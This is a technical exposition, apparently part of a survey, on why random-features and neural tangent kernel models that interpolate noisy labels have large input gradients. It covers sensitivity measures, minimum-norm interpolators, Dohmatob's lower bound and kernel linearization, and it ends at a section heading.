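# Non-robustness of interpolating random-features and tangent-kernel models

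## Interpolation, linearized networks and ways to measure sensitivity

Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and training can bring their error on those examples to zero even when some of the labels are wrong. These networks also tend to be fragile, so a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can alter the predicted class. It is hard to say whether fitting the training data exactly forces a model to react strongly to small changes in its input, because there is no known formula for what training produces in general. Two simplified models do have such a formula. The random-features (RF) model trains only the last layer of a network, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model replaces the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights.

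### Noisy labels and adversarial examples

The training set consists of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, with inputs $x_i$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and labels $y_i = g(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$. Here $g$ is the target function and $\varepsilon_i$ is label noise, which cannot be predicted from the input (for example, a measurement error or a mislabelled photograph). If the noise has variance $\zeta^2$, even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of $\zeta^2$ on new data. This is called the Bayes error.

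A model interpolates when $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every training example, including noisy ones. Memorization is a weaker condition, which Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, defines as having a training error of at most half the Bayes error, remarking that any other fixed fraction would also work. A model that had learned $g$ perfectly would still have a training error near the Bayes error $\zeta^2$, so a model with a much lower error must have fitted the noise in individual examples. In the extreme case, where labels are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability regardless of the input, a model can fit them only by memorizing.

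An adversarial example is an input $x + \Delta$ in which $\Delta$ is small compared with $x$ but chosen to change the output as much as possible. Random noise of the same size often changes the output very little.

Interpolation does not obviously make such examples easier to find. Two random inputs of norm 1 in high dimension lie about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a function can go from the label $-1$ at one to $+1$ at the other with a slope of only $\sqrt{2}$. Fitting any single pair of examples therefore doesn't require a steep function. If steepness is unavoidable, it must come from fitting many noisy labels at once with a restricted family of functions, and the lower bounds on input gradients address this case.

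### From a two-layer network to two linear models

The starting point is a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

The vectors $w_j \in \mathbb{R}^d$ are the hidden weights, $v_j \in \mathbb{R}$ are the output weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max(t, 0)$. Many papers put a factor such as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in front of the sum, which largely determines how the network trains.

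Suppose training changes each $v_j$ by $a_j$ and each $w_j$ by $b_j$. If the changes are small, a first-order Taylor expansion in the weights gives

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\, \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\, b_j^\top x,$$

where $f_0$ is the function the network computes before training and the $w_j$ and $v_j$ on the right keep their random initial values. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, read both simplified models off this expansion. The first sum is the RF model, with feature map

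$$\Phi_{\mathrm{RF}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\big(\sigma(w_1^\top x), \dots, \sigma(w_k^\top x)\big)$$

and $p = k$ trainable parameters. The second sum is the NTK model. After the $b_j$ absorb the output weights, its feature map is

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\big(\sigma'(w_1^\top x)\,x, \dots, \sigma'(w_k^\top x)\,x\big),$$

which has $p = kd$ parameters, since every neuron contributes a whole vector. (Strictly, the tangent model of the full network contains both sums. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that fitting both behaves very much like fitting the second alone, so theorists often drop the first.)

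Each model has the form $f(x) = \Phi(x)^\top \theta$, which is linear in the parameters $\theta$ but not in the input $x$. The RF model is a two-layer network of width $k$ with frozen hidden weights. The NTK model is not itself such a network, but Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, approximate it arbitrarily closely with a network of $2k$ neurons. They pair the neurons so that the difference $[\sigma((w_j + \epsilon b_j)^\top x) - \sigma(w_j^\top x)]/\epsilon$ tends to $\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\, b_j^\top x$ as $\epsilon \to 0$.

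For many purposes the features themselves matter less than their inner products, which form the kernel $K(x, x') = \Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x')$:

$$K_{\mathrm{RF}}(x,x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma(w_j^\top x'), \qquad K_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x,x') = (x^\top x')\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x').$$

As the width grows, the averages over neurons tend to expectations over the random weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives closed forms of these expectations for the ReLU in terms of the angle $\varphi$ between $x$ and $x'$. With Gaussian weights scaled so that $w^\top x$ has variance 1, the average in the RF kernel tends to $(\sin\varphi + (\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi)/2\pi$, and the one in the NTK kernel to $(\pi - \varphi)/2\pi$. An infinitely wide model therefore compares inputs of equal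 norm by their angle alone, and a finite-width model approximates that comparison randomly.

### The minimum-norm interpolator

Stack the training features into an $n \times p$ matrix $\Phi$ and write $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If $p > n$ and $K$ is invertible, infinitely many parameter vectors satisfy $\Phi\theta = y$. The shortest of them is

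$$\hat\theta = \Phi^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \text{with predictions} \qquad \hat f(x) = K(x, X)\, K^{-1} y,$$

where $K(x, X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the $n$ training inputs.

Gradient descent finds this solution without any instruction to keep $\theta$ short. The gradient of the squared training error is proportional to $\Phi^\top(\Phi\theta - y)$, a weighted sum of the $n$ training feature vectors. Starting from $\theta = 0$, every step adds another such sum, so $\theta$ never leaves the space that those $n$ vectors span. That space contains exactly one interpolating solution, namely $\hat\theta$. Any other solution has the form $\hat\theta + u$ with $\Phi u = 0$; since $u$ is orthogonal to all the training features, it is orthogonal to $\hat\theta$ as well, and $\lVert\hat\theta + u\rVert^2 = \lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2$. With a small enough step size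 the training error goes to zero, and the only place it can do so is $\hat\theta$. From a nonzero start $\theta_0$ the same argument leads to the interpolator nearest to $\theta_0$,

$$\theta_0 + \Phi^\top K^{-1}(y - \Phi\theta_0).$$

The norm that training minimizes depends on the algorithm. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that if the hidden layer learns $s$ times as fast as the output layer (in suitably normalized features), training minimizes $\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2/s$ instead of the plain sum of squares. An explicit ridge penalty on the parameter norm replaces $K^{-1}$ with $(K + n\lambda I)^{-1}$, so the model fits the training data less closely but $\theta$ has a smaller norm.

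So gradient descent converges to the interpolator whose parameter vector $\hat\theta$ has the smallest Euclidean norm, which need not be the one with the smallest input gradient. The input gradient of the trained model is the derivative of the feature map applied to $\hat\theta$, and its size depends on the features, the activation and the data as much as on the norm of $\hat\theta$.

### Lazy and rich training

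A real network moves its hidden weights during training, so it needs an argument to say when the linear models describe it. Chizat and colleagues supply one for the squared loss. Training stays close to the linear approximation when

$$\kappa = \lVert f_0 - y\rVert\, \frac{\lVert D^2 f_0\rVert}{\lVert D f_0\rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where $D$ and $D^2$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at the start, and $y$ stands for the target. Now multiply the network's output by a factor $\alpha$. The second derivative grows like $\alpha$ and the squared first derivative like $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$, provided the initial output doesn't grow too. In plainer terms, an amplifier on the output lets tiny weight changes fit the labels, and over tiny changes a smooth network is nearly indistinguishable from its tangent. This is the lazy regime. In the rich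 regime the hidden weights travel far enough to form features of their own.

Larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger output factor. For example, doubling every weight of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its output by four. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) proves that, for an $L$-layer network of this kind, scaling all initial weights by $\alpha$ and the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ yields the same function at every moment of training as scaling the output by $\alpha^L$.

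Whether a very wide network becomes lazy depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Chizat and colleagues show that with a factor of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and random initial weights of mean zero, $\kappa$ tends to zero as the network widens, so very wide networks become lazy. With a factor of $1/k$, $\kappa$ does not tend to zero, and the hidden weights keep moving however many neurons there are (theorists call this the mean-field limit).

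Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 100-dimensional inputs to imitate a network with three neurons. Under the $1/\sqrt{k}$ scaling, the test error got worse as the width grew, while under $1/k$ it stayed near zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. The lazy version also classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, although it had more than enough parameters to fit them all. The likely cause is poor conditioning, which means that some directions in a linear problem converge so slowly that training stops long before it has fitted them. Gradient descent eventually reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, but for a deep network this can take a very long time.

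Few networks in use are at either extreme. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on output scale in networks of finite width, with smaller outputs favouring feature learning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum, where a network's position depends on both the overall size of the initial weights and their relative size in different layers. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) think a single axis is too coarse, since setups that all count as rich can organize their internal representations quite differently.

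A lazily trained network fits the residuals $y - f_0(x_i)$, where $f_0$ is the random function it computes at initialization, and then adds $f_0$ back, so the final predictor still contains $f_0$. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, treat this as an intermediate regime and analyse the NTK model both with and without $f_0$, because $f_0$ can add to the input gradient. Chizat and colleagues make $f_0$ exactly zero by pairing every neuron with a copy that starts with the same hidden weights and the opposite output weight, and both neurons remain trainable.

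### Four measures of sensitivity

Near an input $x$, a small perturbation $\Delta$ changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)^\top \Delta$, where the gradient is now with respect to the input. For a given length of $\Delta$, this change is largest when $\Delta$ points along the gradient, where it equals $\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, let the attacker move the input by a fixed fraction $\delta$ of its norm, because altering every pixel of an image by a given amount moves the image by a fraction of its norm that doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The output can then change by $\delta\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$, and they call $S(x) = \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ the sensitivity. For a robust model, $S(x)$ stays bounded as $d$ and $n$ grow.

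Other papers measure related quantities, and much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes down to what they average over.

| Measure | Formula | Over inputs | Over directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | $\sup_{x \neq x'} \lvert f(x) - f(x')\rvert / \lVert x - x'\rVert$ | worst case | worst case |
| Sensitivity | $\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ | at a typical test input | worst case |
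| Gradient energy | $\mathbb{E}_x \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$ | average | worst case |
| Average stability | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\nabla f(x)^\top(\hat x - x)\rvert$, with $\hat x$ random in a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$ | average | average |

A small Lipschitz constant is the strongest guarantee of the four, but a large one may mean little, because the function could be steep only where data never fall. Dohmatob and Bietti give the example $f(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top B x$, with Gaussian inputs of norm about $\sqrt{d}$. Its gradient is $Bx$, and its gradient energy is the sum of the squared entries of $B$. If $B$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, the root of the energy is 1, but the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$ is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 when $d = 10{,}000$.

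Gradient energy averages over inputs but lets the attacker choose the direction of the perturbation at each one. Dohmatob and Bietti show that it is the limit, as $\delta$ goes to zero, of the average squared output change under the best attack of size $\delta$, divided by $\delta^2$. On spherical data, Dohmatob uses only the part of the gradient tangent to the sphere, so that moving an input towards or away from the origin doesn't count. Because gradient energy is an average of squares, a few inputs where the model is very steep can dominate it. A result that $S(x)$ is large with high probability over a new input is stronger evidence of non-robustness, since a few such inputs can't account for it.

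Average stability is by far the most lenient measure. In high dimension a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the expected response to a random perturbation is only about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ times the worst-case response, or 1/125 of it for $d = 10{,}000$. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) uses this measure to study how width, depth and initialization affect networks in lazy and non-lazy training. Bombari and colleagues point out that the paper's results concern average robustness and are not directly comparable with results on adversarial perturbations.

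### Output size and data scaling

Dividing a model's output by 100 reduces its Lipschitz constant, sensitivity and average stability by a factor of 100, and its gradient energy by a factor of 10,000. But if the model classifies by the sign of its output, its predictions don't change and the same attacks still work. A small gradient is therefore evidence of robustness only if the output is not also small.

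The quantity that survives rescaling is the distance to a sign change. To first order, flipping the sign at $x$ requires a $\Delta$ with $\nabla f(x)^\top \Delta = -f(x)$, and the shortest such $\Delta$ has length

$$\frac{\lvert f(x)\rvert}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}, \qquad \text{or, as a fraction of the input's norm,} \qquad \frac{\lvert f(x)\rvert}{S(x)}.$$

This is exact for a linear function but an estimate for a nonlinear one. Dividing $\lvert f(x)\rvert$ by the Lipschitz constant instead gives a distance within which the sign cannot change. Bombari and colleagues assume outputs of order 1, under which $S(x)$ alone is enough to assess robustness. Interpolation guarantees outputs of that size only at the training inputs, where they equal the labels. If a model's typical test output is close to zero, a very small perturbation can flip its sign even when the gradient is modest.

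Finally, comparisons between papers must account for the scale of the data. Dohmatob uses inputs of norm 1, while Bombari and colleagues use norm $\sqrt{d}$, the scale of images whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. For a function $f$ on inputs of norm $\sqrt{d}$, let $h(u) = f(\sqrt{d}\,u)$ be the corresponding function on inputs of norm 1. By the chain rule, $\lVert\nabla h(u)\rVert = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ at $x = \sqrt{d}\,u$. Rescaling to unit norm therefore multiplies gradients and Lipschitz constants by $\sqrt{d}$ and gradient energies by $d$. Sensitivity does not change, and for unit-norm inputs it equals the norm of the gradient.

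A gradient of order 1 therefore describes a robust model in one convention and a fragile one in the other. Take $f(x) = q^\top x$ with $q$ of length 1, on random inputs of norm $\sqrt{d}$. Outputs are typically around 1 and the gradient has norm exactly 1, but the sensitivity is $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$, moving an input by about 1% of its norm is typically enough to flip the sign of the output. Dohmatob and Bietti avoid the dependence on units by dividing a model's gradient energy by that of the function it is meant to learn. A ratio of 1 then means that the model is as steep as its target, which may already be steep, as $q^\top x$ is.

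## Why fitting noisy labels forces large input gradients

A linear function $f(x) = w^\top x$ is the simplest model that can interpolate, and it shows most of what happens in infinitely wide RF and NTK models. If we draw $n$ inputs at random from the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, with $n < d$, and label each one $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin, the best possible predictor is the constant 0, which has an average squared error of 1.

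### One hundred coin tosses in 1,000 dimensions

Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator has weights

$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y, \qquad \lVert \hat w\rVert^2 = y^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

A linear function with weight vector $\hat w$ has input gradient $\hat w$ everywhere, so $\lVert\hat w\rVert$ is also its Lipschitz constant and, for inputs of norm 1, its sensitivity.

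Take $n = 100$ and $d = 1000$. Two random inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of around $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.03$. If they were exactly perpendicular, $\hat w$ would be $\sum_i y_i x_i$, a sum of 100 perpendicular unit vectors, and its length would be $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The small overlaps lengthen it slightly. Because the coin tosses are independent, the terms of $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$ that involve two different labels average to zero, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$. The $i$-th entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from $x_i$ to the space spanned by the other 99 inputs, and that squared distance is about $1 - n/d = 0.9$. Hence

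$$\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 \approx \frac{n}{1 - n/d} \approx 111, \qquad \lVert\hat w\rVert \approx 10.5.$$

A step of length 0.095 along $\hat w$ therefore changes the output by 1, the full size of a label. With more data the norm of $\hat w$ grows, to about 32 at $n = 500$ and 95 at $n = 900$, where the inputs nearly span the space and leave few free directions for fitting each new label. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, prove that the norm is at most $\sqrt{2n}$ as long as $n$ is a small enough fraction of $d$, so in that range it does grow like $\sqrt{n}$.

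At a training point the output is $\pm 1$, so the distance to a sign change is $1/10.5 \approx 0.095$, or 9.5% of the input's norm. At a new random input the output is typically only about $10.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.33$ in size, and the median distance is about 0.021. Training points are thus more than four times as far from a sign change as a typical new point, so testing this model only on its training data would overstate its robustness.

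The figure of 0.021 does not depend on the labels. When $d = 1000$, any hyperplane through the origin passes within 0.021 of half the sphere, including the decision boundary of a perfectly learned linear target. The noisy labels make the output steeper. Small steps in the input change the interpolator's output by large amounts, although the best predictor for these data is flat.

Noise alone doesn't force this. Bubeck and colleagues fit the same kind of data with

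$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\, y_i\, \max(x_i^\top x - 0.9,\, 0),$$

a ReLU network with one neuron per example and a threshold in each neuron. Neuron $i$ is active only on a small cap of the sphere around $x_i$, where it rises to exactly $y_i$. The caps don't overlap, so the slope never exceeds 10, however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples in 100,000 dimensions, the linear interpolator has a slope of about 105 and this network still has a slope of 10. In 1,000 dimensions a cap covers less than one part in $10^{350}$ of the sphere, so at a new random input both the output and the gradient are zero for all practical purposes. (It is a useless predictor in general, but for coin tosses zero is the right answer.) The network can do this because its hidden weights point at the training inputs. A model with features fixed in advance has to fit the labels with whatever functions those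 features supply, and the general argument is about such models.

### From training error to gradient

Dohmatob proves the general result for functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, K(x_i, x),$$

where $K$ is the model's kernel. This family contains the minimum-norm interpolator, with $c = K^{-1}y$, and every ridge-penalized fit as well. (Without arguments, $K$ is again the kernel matrix of the training inputs.) The norm of such a function is $\lVert f\rVert_K = \sqrt{c^\top K c}$, which equals the length of the parameter vector $\theta$.

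The test error of any $f$ is at least the Bayes error $\zeta^2$, so if $f$ has a training error of $\varepsilon < \zeta^2$, its test error exceeds its training error by at least $\zeta^2 - \varepsilon$.

A function of small norm can't have a gap like that. To see why, ask how well functions with $\lVert\theta\rVert \le r$ can match $n$ random signs $s_i$. The best average agreement is

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert \le r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, \theta^\top\Phi(x_i) = \frac{r}{n}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, \Phi(x_i)\Big\rVert,$$

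and since the signs are random, the sum on the right has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single feature vector. The agreement is therefore of order $r/\sqrt{n}$. Statisticians call its average the Rademacher complexity of the family, and standard theorems bound the gap between test and training error by a multiple of it. For the gap to reach $\zeta^2 - \varepsilon$, the norm must satisfy

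$$\lVert f\rVert_K \gtrsim (\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, when the features have bounded length. Dohmatob compares this with an earlier bound by Belkin, Ma and Mandal, which grows like the exponential of $n^{1/d}$. In a fixed low dimension theirs is much stronger, but when $d$ grows along with $n$ the quantity $n^{1/d}$ tends to 1 and their bound stays constant.

A large norm need not mean a large gradient. For many kernels the norm limits the gradient from above, but a function can have a huge norm because of fine structure in places that data hardly ever reach. The bridge from one to the other is the Poincaré inequality on the sphere. Write $G(f)$ for the gradient energy along the sphere. Then

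$$G(f) \ge (d-1)\, \mathrm{Var}_x f(x),$$

where the variance is over a new random input. In high dimension almost all of the sphere lies close to any given equator, so a function with gentle slopes has nearly the same value almost everywhere. To vary noticeably from one random input to the next, it must be steep.

For a linear function, the two sides of the inequality are equal. In the worked example, the outputs at new inputs have variance $111/1000 \approx 0.11$, so memorizing all 100 coin tosses raises the test error only from 1 to about 1.11. But the gradient energy is about 111, because it equals this variance multiplied by 999, roughly the dimension. Interpolation that barely raises test error can still be bad for robustness, and Dohmatob warns against unpenalized interpolation with infinitely wide networks for this reason.

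What remains is to show that a memorizing $f$ does vary over new inputs. Its variance is a quadratic form in the coefficients: $d\,\mathrm{Var}_x f(x) = c^\top C c$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the $n$ numbers $\sqrt{d}\,K(x_i, x)$ for a random $x$. If $\lambda_{\min}(C)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$ and $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, then

$$c^\top C c \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(C)\,\lVert c\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_{\min}(C)}{\lambda_{\max}(K)}\, \lVert f\rVert_K^2.$$

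The large norm makes the gradient energy large when the ratio of eigenvalues is bounded away from zero, a condition that depends on the kernel.

### The theorems for infinite width

For inputs of norm 1, the infinite-width RF and NTK kernels have the form $K(x, x') = \psi(x^\top x')$. In this notation, and with the same weight scaling as before, the ReLU kernels are

$$\psi_{\mathrm{RF}}(t) = \frac{\sqrt{1-t^2} + t\,(\pi - \arccos t)}{2\pi}, \qquad \psi_{\mathrm{NTK}}(t) = \frac{t\,(\pi - \arccos t)}{2\pi}.$$

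Dohmatob's theorem covers all kernels of this type under the following conditions:

- The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels contain noise of at least some fixed variance.
- $n$ and $d$ grow together, with $n/d$ staying below a fixed number smaller than 1.
- $\psi$ is three times continuously differentiable at 0, and $\psi'(0) \neq 0$.

Then, with probability tending to 1, every function in the family above with training error $\varepsilon < \zeta^2$ satisfies

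$$\sqrt{G(f)} \;\gtrsim\; (\zeta^2 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels meet the conditions, and so do the infinite-width RF and NTK kernels for the ReLU, tanh and the Gaussian error function. The Lipschitz constant is never smaller than $\sqrt{G(f)}$, so it obeys the same bound. Since the inequality holds for every member of the family, choosing a different ridge penalty helps only to the extent that it raises the training error.

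The rate $\sqrt{n}$ can't be improved for the ReLU RF model. On the unit sphere the Lipschitz constant of a function in this model is at most its norm, and the minimum-norm interpolator has

$$\lVert\hat f\rVert_K^2 = y^\top K^{-1} y \le \frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\min}(K)}.$$

The squared length of the label vector is of order $n$, and Dohmatob shows that the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays above a positive constant. So the Lipschitz constant is at most of order $\sqrt{n}$. For 100 coin-toss labels in 1,000 dimensions, the upper bound is about 12 with the constants included.

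Dohmatob also computed these infinite-width interpolators numerically, with $d = 500$ and $n$ from 100 to 1,000, and measured their gradients at 500 random inputs. For the ReLU and the error function, $\sqrt{G}$ grew linearly with $\sqrt{n}$, and it kept growing beyond $n = d$, where the theorem no longer applies. For the absolute value $\sigma(t) = |t|$, it stayed flat. This activation violates the condition $\psi'(0) \ne 0$ because the power series of both its kernels have no linear term and go from a constant or zero directly to $t^2$.

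### Why the linear part of the kernel decides

Different random high-dimensional inputs have inner products around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is close to 0 when $d$ is large, and an input's inner product with itself is 1. The kernel matrix therefore depends only on how $\psi$ behaves near 0 and on the value $\psi(1)$. This is why one derivative at one point matters so much, even though a kernel such as $\psi_{\mathrm{RF}}$ can represent very complicated functions.

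El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, made this precise. When $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, and under moment conditions on the data, the kernel matrix approaches

$$K \approx \Big(\psi(0) + \frac{\psi''(0)}{2d}\Big)\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \psi'(0)\, XX^\top + v\, I, \qquad v = \psi(1) - \psi(0) - \psi'(0),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two sides tends to zero in absolute value. Off the diagonal this is a Taylor expansion. The difficulty is that there are $n^2$ entries, so many small errors could add up to a large one. El Karoui shows that the second-order terms add up to nothing more than a small constant in every entry and that the third-order terms vanish. On the diagonal, where the inner product is 1, the expansion around 0 misses the true value by $v$, and this produces the last term. El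 Karoui called it surprising that the problem becomes "essentially linear", since people use kernels precisely to get away from linear methods.

The fitted function splits in the same way. At a new input every $x_i^\top x$ is close to 0, so

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\psi(x_i^\top x) \;\approx\; \psi(0)\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i + \psi'(0)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x.$$

This is a linear function with weight vector $\psi'(0)\,X^\top c$. At the training input $x_i$, the interpolator has an additional term $v\,c_i$, which is absent at almost all new inputs. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) describes the interpolator as the sum of a simple component, which is linear ridge regression with a penalty proportional to $v/\psi'(0)$, and a spiky component that fits the linear part's residuals.

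The spikes are not steep. For the ReLU NTK, the extra term at distance 1 from a training point is still a sixth of its full height. They look like spikes only because random inputs lie about $\sqrt{2}$ away from every training point, where the extra term is practically zero.

The kernel model has spikes similar to Bubeck and colleagues' caps, but it can't use them to fit the noise while keeping the linear part flat, because one coefficient $c_i$ controls both. A spike of height $v\,c_i$ at $x_i$ comes with a linear term $\psi'(0)\,c_i\,x_i$ that extends over the whole sphere. Fitting noise requires coefficients of order 1 at most of the training points, and $n$ linear terms in nearly perpendicular directions add up to a vector of length of order $\sqrt{n}$, as in the linear model.

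For the example with 100 coin tosses in 1,000 dimensions, the linearized formulas give these values:

| Model | $\psi'(0)$ | $v$ | Share of the labels fitted by the linear part | Gradient norm at a typical new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | all | 10.5 |
| ReLU RF, infinite width | 0.25 | 0.09 | about 72% | about 7.3 |
| ReLU NTK, infinite width | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 49% | about 4.9 |

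In the NTK model, the spikes account for more than half of the fitting and reduce the gradient to less than half that of the linear model, but this changes only the constant in front of $\sqrt{n}$.

If $\psi'(0) = 0$, the spikes come without a linear term, and the interpolator can fit every label while staying almost flat at new inputs, as happened with the absolute value. For weights scaled as above, $\psi'(0)$ in both the RF and NTK kernels equals the square of the activation's average slope $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The slope of $|t|$ is $-1$ for negative $t$ and $+1$ for positive $t$, so it averages to zero. The ReLU has an average slope of $1/2$, which gives the 0.25 in the table. Bombari and colleagues' theorem for RF models of finite width also requires a nonzero average slope.

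The linearization also shows why the proof needs $n < d$. For kernels with a linear part, the matrix $C$ is close to $\psi'(0)^2\, XX^\top$, whose smallest eigenvalue is about $\psi'(0)^2\,(1 - \sqrt{n/d})^2$ and shrinks to zero as $n$ approaches $d$. Beyond that point, there are coefficient vectors $c \neq 0$ with $\sum_i c_i x_i = 0$, so a function can have spikes whose linear terms cancel exactly, and the lower bound no longer holds. If $n$ grows like a higher power of $d$, the linear approximation of the kernel matrix also fails. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) covers these polynomial scalings.

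There is a flaw in one step of Dohmatob's proof. To bound $\lambda_{\max}(K)$, he drops the constant term $\psi(0)\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, on the ground that a matrix of rank one does not affect the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues. That is true of the distribution as a whole but not of the largest eigenvalue. For the ReLU RF kernel this term alone contributes an eigenvalue of $n/2\pi$, which is 16 for $n = 100$ and grows without limit. The theorem survives, however. Subtract from the labels and from the predictions their averages over the training set. The constant term then disappears, and the rest of the kernel matrix has bounded eigenvalues, so it can turn the coefficients $c$ into noisy labels only if $\lVert c\rVert$ is itself of order $\sqrt{n}$. Together with the bound on $C$, this gives $\sqrt{G(f)}$ of order $\sqrt{n}$ without using $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ at all. (Dohmatob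 sketches a similar direct bound on $c$ in an appendix, as a way to get rid of the logarithmic factors.)

### What the argument loses without label noise

With $\zeta^2 = 0$ a model can have zero training error and zero test error at once. There is no gap, and the lower bound becomes zero. In the linear model one can see that the conclusion fails too. Suppose $y_i = w_0^\top x_i$ exactly, with $\lVert w_0\rVert = 1$. The minimum-norm interpolator is then the projection of $w_0$ onto the space spanned by the inputs, so its norm is at most 1 however large $n$ is. For $n = 100$ and $d = 1000$ it is about $\sqrt{n/d} \approx 0.32$. Adding noise of variance $\zeta^2$ gives

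$$\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 \approx \frac{n}{d} + \zeta^2\,\frac{n}{1 - n/d},$$

where the noise term is what Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, obtain, up to a factor of $d$, as the variance of the model's predictions. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 is enough to raise the norm from 0.32 to 1.1.

This comparison depends on the size of the target. On the unit sphere, a target with $\lVert w_0\rVert = 1$ has outputs of around $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.03$, so noise of 0.1 is three times the signal. If we rescale the target so that its outputs are typically around 1, like the labels, then $\lVert w_0\rVert = \sqrt{d} \approx 32$, and the interpolator of 100 noiseless labels has norm 10, almost the same as for coin tosses. Fitting labels of size 1 at 100 nearly perpendicular inputs requires a weight vector of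 about that length, whether the labels come from a target or from noise.

The Poincaré inequality extends this to every function. Any function with variance 1 over the uniform sphere has $\sqrt{G}$ of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, which for $n < d$ is no smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ (constants aside). A target with this variance is therefore at least as steep as the theorem's lower bound for a memorizing model. The theorem shows that memorization makes a model much steeper than necessary when the best predictor is nearly flat, as it is for coin tosses, but not that the model would have been robust with clean labels.

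How much of this applies to real data depends on the data's geometry. El Karoui points out that the standard random models place all data points near a sphere and almost perpendicular to one another, and real datasets may or may not look like this. For example, if the data form two well-separated clusters, a function can go from $-1$ on one to $+1$ on the other with a moderate slope, so a robust target need not be nearly constant.

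A deterministic target can also act as noise. Bartlett and colleagues compute the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator when $n$ is proportional to $d$, for a target that may have linear and nonlinear parts. The model learns nothing of the nonlinear part. The variance of that part adds to the test error twice, once in full and once multiplied by the same factor as the label-noise variance. A kernel model in this regime thus fits the nonlinear part of a noiseless target the way it fits random labels, with spikes at the training points and a random linear function everywhere else.

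## Random-features models of finite width

An infinitely wide RF model with a common activation such as the ReLU is steep at new inputs once it has fitted noisy labels. Models used in practice have a finite number $k$ of random neurons. Adding neurons makes such a model more robust only up to a point, because it shrinks the part of the gradient due to finite width but leaves the infinite-width gradient.

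### Width in proportion to dimension

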